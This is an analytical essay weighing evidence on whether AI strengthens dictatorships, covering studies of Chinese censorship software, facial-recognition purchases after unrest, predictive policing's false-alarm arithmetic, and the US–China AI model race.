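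Brynjolfsson and Hitzig draw their evidence from American business, much of it from before modern AI. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each store when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. The four largest retailers' share of the American market rose from less than 15 percent in the 1970s to more than 40 percent. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that some knowledge will stay local, especially about rare situations, and that people may want humans to keep making certain decisions. They expect these exceptions to shrink as AI improves.

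Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, doubts that the effect runs only one way. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, he argues that a franchise's headquarters has its own know-how, for example about marketing and supply chains. AI could pass that to the café owner, who might then manage without headquarters. He also has "quibbles" with drawing conclusions about Hayek and command economies from a model of a company.

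He is right about the leap. In the model, knowledge reaches headquarters undistorted, which is a reasonable assumption for a cash register but a poor one for a mayor whose promotion depends on growth. A café chain also has competitors and can look up the market price of flour, while a planner who has abolished markets has no market prices to consult. The paper does support Harari against Hayek, because it explains how AI could move some local knowledge to the center, but it doesn't answer Farrell's objection about fear and false reporting.

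The paper's argument doesn't favor dictatorships either, since companies in democracies can also centralize, as Walmart did. Acemoglu worried about this corporate centralization, pointing out that Google and Microsoft were leading the development of AI and were in the business of centralizing information. He concluded that anyone who shares Hayek's preference for decentralization may now have to accept more regulation.

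### False alarms and missed threats

Even if a dictator solves these problems, *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian 2026, Journal of Democracy) argues that using AI to predict who will cause trouble creates a "calibration dilemma." Predictive software gives each person a risk score, and someone has to decide how high a score should prompt the police to act. A low threshold misses few real opponents but leads the police to harass many innocent people, and raising it reduces the harassment but lets more opponents escape.

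Because real opponents are rare, even accurate software mostly flags other people. Suppose 10,000 people in a country of a billion are organizing against the government, and the software catches 99 percent of them while wrongly flagging 0.1 percent of everyone else. It finds 9,900 organizers but raises about a million false alarms, so only about 1 in 100 of the people it flags is an organizer. If the police raise the threshold, the software might wrongly flag only 1 person in 100,000 but catch only 60 percent of the organizers. A police force can handle the resulting 10,000 or so false alarms, but it would miss 4,000 organizers instead of 100.

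Officers could check every alert by hand, but that would lose much of the speed that made the software attractive. AI could do some of the checking, but two systems trained on the same police records may well make the same mistakes.

Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they say no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. Any one system has to trade false alarms against misses, but a better system can have fewer of both. If the hypothetical software still caught 99 percent of the organizers but wrongly flagged only 1 person in 10 million, it would raise about 100 false alarms.

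Their better argument is that such accuracy would be hard to achieve and even harder to maintain. People who know what the software flags invent new slang, leave their phones at home or move to private chats, so a model trained on last month's behavior becomes outdated. Local officials exaggerate threats when the central government demands vigilance and play them down when it demands calm. Companies that sell surveillance systems also have reasons to overstate how well the systems work. The calibration dilemma is thus serious largely because of the same bad data that Farrell wrote about.

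Their main example is the end of China's "zero covid" policy. A health code on people's phones showed green, yellow or red, and a change of color could stop someone from traveling or even leaving home. Some people received red codes by mistake and had no workable way to appeal. In 2022 officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to keep them from traveling to a protest over frozen savings. That November, demonstrators in several cities protested the restrictions by holding up blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no words to ban. On December 7 Beijing announced its broadest easing of restrictions since the pandemic began, while the authorities detained or pressured some of the protesters. Anastasopoulos and Lian call such swings "threshold whiplash."

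The episode shows that protest can break out in one of the most closely watched societies in the world, but it is weaker evidence for the dilemma. Officials designed the codes to find people who might carry a virus, not people who might organize a protest. In Henan they deliberately abused the system, which is a different problem from setting a threshold badly. The policy was also collapsing for other reasons, since the economy was under strain and the Omicron variant spread so easily that only enormous lockdowns could contain it.

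### Ruling with poor information

The Chinese government changed its policy in December 2022, but it stayed in power. In a comment on Farrell's 2023 post, a reader signing as LFC doubted more generally that the Communist Party needed especially good data on public opinion to keep ruling. The party has ruled since 1949, through the Great Leap Forward and the Cultural Revolution, and LFC thought reports from local officials and informers had been good enough. LFC attributed the party's durability to revolution and civil war, which had produced a loyal elite and bound the party closely to the army, as the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way describe in *Revolution and Dictatorship*.

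The critics' arguments are strong against Harari's claim about efficiency. To govern a country well, a ruler has to know which factories are failing, what people need and whether the last policy worked, and false figures damage all of that. The most serious difficulty for the critics is his claim about staying in power, which may take much less knowledge. It may be enough to know who the opposition's leaders are and to have police who will arrest them. Anastasopoulos and Lian concede that AI is good at following people the state already suspects and at filtering predictable content.

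Even the inaccurate system in the invented country would frighten people. An innocent person there has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flagged, while an organizer has a 99 in 100 chance. The million false alarms waste police time and make enemies, but anyone thinking of organizing still has good reason not to. Anastasopoulos and Lian add that people often censor themselves because they overestimate the software. They expect this fear to fade as people see the software fail, which seems more likely where cameras miss masked faces than where police regularly arrest the right person.

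Rulers can still lose power because they don't know what their citizens think. Farrell gives the examples of East Germany before the Berlin Wall fell and Tunisia before the Arab Spring, where people had hidden their anger until a crisis brought it out. When people do this, the government may not see that a small protest is about to become a large one. This is a real objection to the claim about control, but it is a reason to expect occasional surprises more than steady decline, and a surprised government may still have an army to use against protesters.

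AI surveillance did not prevent an uprising in Iran. Many women there went on defying the dress code despite AI cameras like those Harari described, and in January 2026 millions of people protested across all 31 provinces. The regime survived, but this does little to support Harari's argument, because Anastasopoulos and Lian attribute its survival to violence rather than AI. They say it used live ammunition and foreign militias, and may have killed more than 30,000 people.

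## What the evidence shows about dictatorships and AI

Researchers have tested parts of this argument, mostly in China, which combines heavy online censorship with a large AI industry. They have studied how well censorship software works and whether police forces that buy AI face fewer protests. The efficiency claim is harder to test, and people most often cite the race between Chinese and American AI companies as evidence about it.

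### Does repression weaken the AI used to repress?

Eddie Yang's experiment, which Farrell cited to support his own essay, tested whether people's fear of the censors makes the censors' software worse. Yang is now a political scientist at Purdue University, which says the American Journal of Political Science has accepted the paper.

A company trains censorship software on posts its staff deleted and posts they left up. Frightened people write fewer posts that the staff would delete, so the software has fewer examples to learn from. The paper's latest version, Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* (2025), calls this the authoritarian data problem. Deleting posts wouldn't cause this problem alone, because the company can keep copies and train on those, but it can't recover posts that people were too afraid to write.

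Yang began with 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese site similar to Twitter, as Farrell describes the study. He scored them with a model that a Chinese social media company, which he doesn't name, had built to detect politically sensitive content. The software became less accurate as repression increased. The drop was larger in a crisis, "when people reveal their true preferences," according to the abstract of the 2023 version, reprinted in the blog post *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?*

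The finding about crises matters most to a ruler. In a normal month, people might complain online that food deliveries are late. If they suddenly start demanding that the leader resign, software trained on those complaints has little basis for recognizing the demand as forbidden.

Yang then tried adding more Weibo posts, which barely helped because they had the same gaps. But the software improved when he added Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where people had written about similar subjects without Chinese censorship.

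Accounts of that improvement differ. Farrell writes that accuracy "improves significantly." Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, says that academic simulations of the technique found that it does not offset the damage from politically biased data. Both can be right. If, for example, repression had cut a system's accuracy from 90 to 60 percent and foreign posts raised it to 70, the gain would be significant, but most of the loss would remain. Neither Farrell nor Law gives a figure, and Yang's abstract says only that the free world "can help boost" the software, so these sources support a useful gain but not a full recovery of accuracy.

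Law, a Hong Kong activist and former legislator, explains that foreign posts are an imperfect substitute because people in China get around censors with puns, euphemisms and words that sound like forbidden ones, which people on Western platforms have less need to use. He advises Chinese dissidents on those platforms to write plainly, so that the software can't learn code words from their posts.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, may have made it easier for censors to use uncensored data from abroad. Companies train these models on text from around the world, so a censor who starts with one gets some uncensored Chinese writing without having to collect it. *The Party's AI* (2025), a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes how the Chinese Communist Party uses such models to automate censorship and suppress dissent before it spreads. Yang argued in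 August 2024 that better algorithms, more computing power and more data would not be enough to solve the authoritarian data problem. But his experiment suggests that the source of the data matters more than the volume, and language models change the source, although they help less with newly invented code words.

The data problems of dictatorships also affect AI in democracies, at least when people ask about politics. Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, found that language software trained on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese encyclopedia, associated different adjectives with ideas such as democracy and freedom than software trained on the Chinese Wikipedia did. Waight, Yang and their co-authors (2026) reported in Nature that text from Chinese state-coordinated media ends up in the training data of chatbots made elsewhere. According to Clark and Kiderra, in *Governments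 May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web*, the chatbots gave more favorable answers about China in Chinese than in English, and the researchers found similar patterns across 37 countries. Osmonbekov (2026) names OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Opus among the affected models.

Censorship software that misjudges many individual posts may still help the police decide whose posts to read. Cao, Li and Yue (2025), in *AI-tocracy*, tested a commercial Chinese system and found that its decisions differed notably from those of human censors. They concluded that its main strength was profiling users and sorting information on a large scale. According to Law, AI does the initial scan in China and people still decide the ambiguous cases.

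Law gives an example of how the combination performs. At a military parade in September 2025, microphones picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. Discussion of "150 years old" rose on Chinese platforms before the authorities suppressed it. One man sent a colleague a joke about immortality on WeChat, China's main messaging app. The message disappeared from his phone, and the colleague never received it. Officials acted quickly, according to Law, but people still had some time to discuss the remark. Such a short delay usually does a government little harm, but it could do a lot when protests are spreading.

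### Does AI help rulers stay in power?

Yang measured the accuracy of software, which doesn't show whether AI makes a government more secure. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing the control claim in *AI-tocracy*, an earlier paper with the same main title as Cao's. They asked whether Chinese officials buy facial recognition in response to unrest, whether it then reduces unrest, and how the purchases affect its suppliers.

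The researchers combined three sets of records. The first, from a database of world news, covered 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. The second contained almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, including 28,023 in which police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition firms. The third, software registrations, showed what 7,837 such firms had developed. In one contract, from August 2018, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

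To link unrest to purchases, Beraja and colleagues estimated this equation for each prefecture, the level of government below a province, in each quarter of a year:

AI(i, t+1) = β × Unrest(i, t) + α(t) + γ(i) + δ(t) × X(i) + ε(i, t)

The left side is the facial recognition that prefecture i's security agencies bought in the quarter after t. The main coefficient, β, measures how much more a prefecture buys after more unrest. The term α accounts for whatever changed across the whole country in a quarter, such as a national spending drive, and γ accounts for lasting differences between prefectures. X stands for local conditions such as income, population and government revenue, whose effect δ can change over time, and ε is the unexplained remainder.

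The study found that about 18 more incidents of unrest in a quarter went with roughly 0.7 more contracts in the next, compared with an average of 1.7 (a standardized coefficient, β, of about 0.20). This response is modest, since the average prefecture had only 2.4 incidents a quarter. Purchases rose mainly after the unrest rather than before it, which suggests that officials were reacting to it.

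Something else, such as rapid economic change, might still cause both protests and purchases. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, since thunder may keep protesters at home but gives police no obvious reason to buy software. They isolated the part of unrest that they could predict from local weather on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China, and estimated effects of 0.35 to 0.38. These figures depend partly on a random division of the data. When they repeated the main calculation with 100 random divisions, the median estimate was 0.24, so the effect is probably closer to the simpler estimate than the larger figures suggest.

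They used the weather again to test whether the purchases worked. Weather that usually encourages unrest had a smaller effect where the security agencies already had more AI. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies made no such difference, which is a good reason to think policing was responsible. Agencies with more facial recognition also hired fewer police afterward and shifted toward skilled desk jobs.

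This is the best evidence for the control claim, though it covers only a narrow part of that claim. The news database may miss protests, especially where the police are good at keeping them out of the news. Beraja and colleagues answer that China's censors have generally not targeted news of local unrest, and that counts from Radio Free Asia, an American-funded broadcaster, were very similar. The records also end before the protests of late 2022. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* points out that this movement against lockdowns grew over months despite extensive surveillance. A tool that discourages scattered local protests may do much less to prevent protests over a grievance that people share across the country. Beraja and colleagues deny that China's stability rests mainly on AI.

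Data on faces may also be more useful to a dictator than data on opinions. Fear can lead people to write loyal posts, but it doesn't change their faces, so Yang's problem mostly doesn't apply to facial recognition. People can still cover their faces. Jennifer Pan, a Stanford scholar of political communication, recalled that on a recent visit to China, about 90 percent of the women she saw wore masks against the sun, although she thought most did so out of vanity.

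The firms gained too. A firm produced about 10 more software products, an increase of 48.6 percent, within two years of its first contract with a security agency in a prefecture where unrest had been above the median in the previous quarter. Some of these products were for shops and other commercial customers. A firm's chance of starting to export tripled, though from a low level, since the researchers found only 176 export deals among all the firms. Firms without contracts did not seem to do worse as a result.

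Here the control claim lends some support to the efficiency claim, because a state that spends on repression can get commercial innovation in return. But the study compares Chinese firms with other Chinese firms, not China with a democracy. Democracies also develop technology through security spending, and Beraja and colleagues mention DARPA, the American defense research agency whose work led to the internet. They count new software products, most of which are small improvements.

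In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* (2026), Rory Truex interviewed Pan and Molly Roberts, who wrote the encyclopedia study with Yang. Roberts said AI could make surveillance more efficient because governments would have to recruit, train and monitor fewer people whose interests may differ from their own. She also thought a few dominant models made censorship easier, much as a few television channels once did. China can block ChatGPT and control DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, and most people will use what is available.

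Neither Roberts nor Pan thought that AI inherently favored governments. Roberts described a game of cat and mouse in which people learn what the state is watching and change their behavior, and she suggested that activists could use AI to search millions of official documents for signs of corruption. Pan pointed out that China had mass surveillance before chatbots existed. She added that AI also produces more text for the state to search, so it's unclear whether censorship will become cheaper overall. Chinese companies also publish many of their models for download, which lets people alter them to remove some of the political restrictions.

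Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, is more worried. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), which Truex quotes, he argues that autocrats still depend on people to enforce their rule, and that there are often limits to how cruel those people will be. Rulers with powerful enough AI would not face those limits. Steven Feldstein made part of this argument earlier, in a paper whose abstract appears in The Living Library. He wrote that AI's main advantages for autocrats include lower costs and a solution to the problem of disloyal agents.

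Amodei has identified a factor that matters a great deal to a regime's survival, its dependence on people who can refuse orders. Ceaușescu fell after his army changed sides, and an army of machines might not have done so. So far, the evidence shows AI replacing some of the people who carry out surveillance and censorship, but not those who arrest and shoot. The Iranian government still relied on armed men in January 2026. Law also reports that China still needs human censors for difficult cases, which are likely to multiply in a crisis. If Yang is right, the software would be least reliable when a ruler who had dismissed the censors needed it most. Amodei's argument is therefore a forecast about much more capable systems, and it assumes that those systems will obey the ruler, which Harari no longer assumes.

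It is unclear whether AI has made repression cheaper overall. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes a dramatic fall in the cost and labor of large-scale surveillance. Law replies that nobody knows whether China's spending on what it calls "stability maintenance" has fallen significantly. A Taiwanese defense institute put that spending at about 1,332 billion yuan in 2019, more than the official military budget of 1,190 billion. Surveillance could have become cheaper without lowering total spending if the government has used it to watch more people.

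### Has pooling citizens' data put a dictatorship ahead?

Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist and investor who had run Google's business in China, predicted in *AI Superpowers* (2018) that China's wealth of data would give it an advantage in AI. He compared data to oil and China to Saudi Arabia. His forecast resembles Harari's example of a country with a billion people's records in a single database, but Lee was thinking mostly of the data companies collect when people use their phones to pay, order food or rent bicycles.

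Eight years later, the strongest public models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind. Lee was right that China would be a serious competitor, but its extra data has not put it ahead.

One reason is that leading models learn little from police files, medical records and payment histories. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of web pages, books and computer code. They then train it further on examples and ratings from people, and on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. Records of a billion people's daily habits won't help a model prove a theorem, and developers in both countries can collect text from the public internet.

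Data that only a state holds matters more for specialized systems than for general models. Beraja and colleagues think that access to police data partly explains why the facial-recognition firms developed so much new software, since a firm can use what it learns from police cameras in a product for shops. Harari's DNA database might do the same for medicine. China's data advantage may be real in some industries, even though it has not determined who builds the best general models.

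Censorship has also done less damage than one might expect. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) argues that censorship always has an economic cost because it makes information more expensive. Yet Roberts and Pan agreed that Chinese models perform very well on science and other subjects unrelated to politics. Censorship can still disrupt ordinary tasks. Pan was using DeepSeek to plan a family visit to the Great Wall when the conversation reached Mao Zedong, and the program erased the whole chat, including the ticket prices and opening times she wanted. She said nobody knows how often this happens.

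The gap of some months is also a poor measure of how well AI develops under either political system. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. American companies have spent far more on data centers than Chinese companies have, and they employ many researchers who grew up in China. These factors would tend to put Chinese developers behind even if their form of government made no difference.

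Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, works in Chinese developers' favor because it can save much of the cost of finding out how to make a model good. American officials have accused Chinese companies of copying American models this way. If Chinese developers rely on it heavily, the gap between the two countries' models understates the American lead in original research. The chip controls, on the other hand, may make China's researchers look less capable than they are. Nobody knows how large either effect is, so nobody can separate them from the effect of dictatorship.

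Even a perfect measure of the gap would compare only two countries. China and the United States differ in wealth, population, language and universities as well as in how they choose their rulers, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters. The efficiency claim is also about growth and good decisions in general, and a country can build excellent chatbots while misjudging its housing market or an epidemic.

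Competition between American and Chinese AI companies is an imperfect test of the thesis that AI favors centralization. Chinese companies such as Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek compete with one another much as American companies do, and they publish many of their models for rivals to study. The Chinese state controls the models' political output, but it did not design them centrally.
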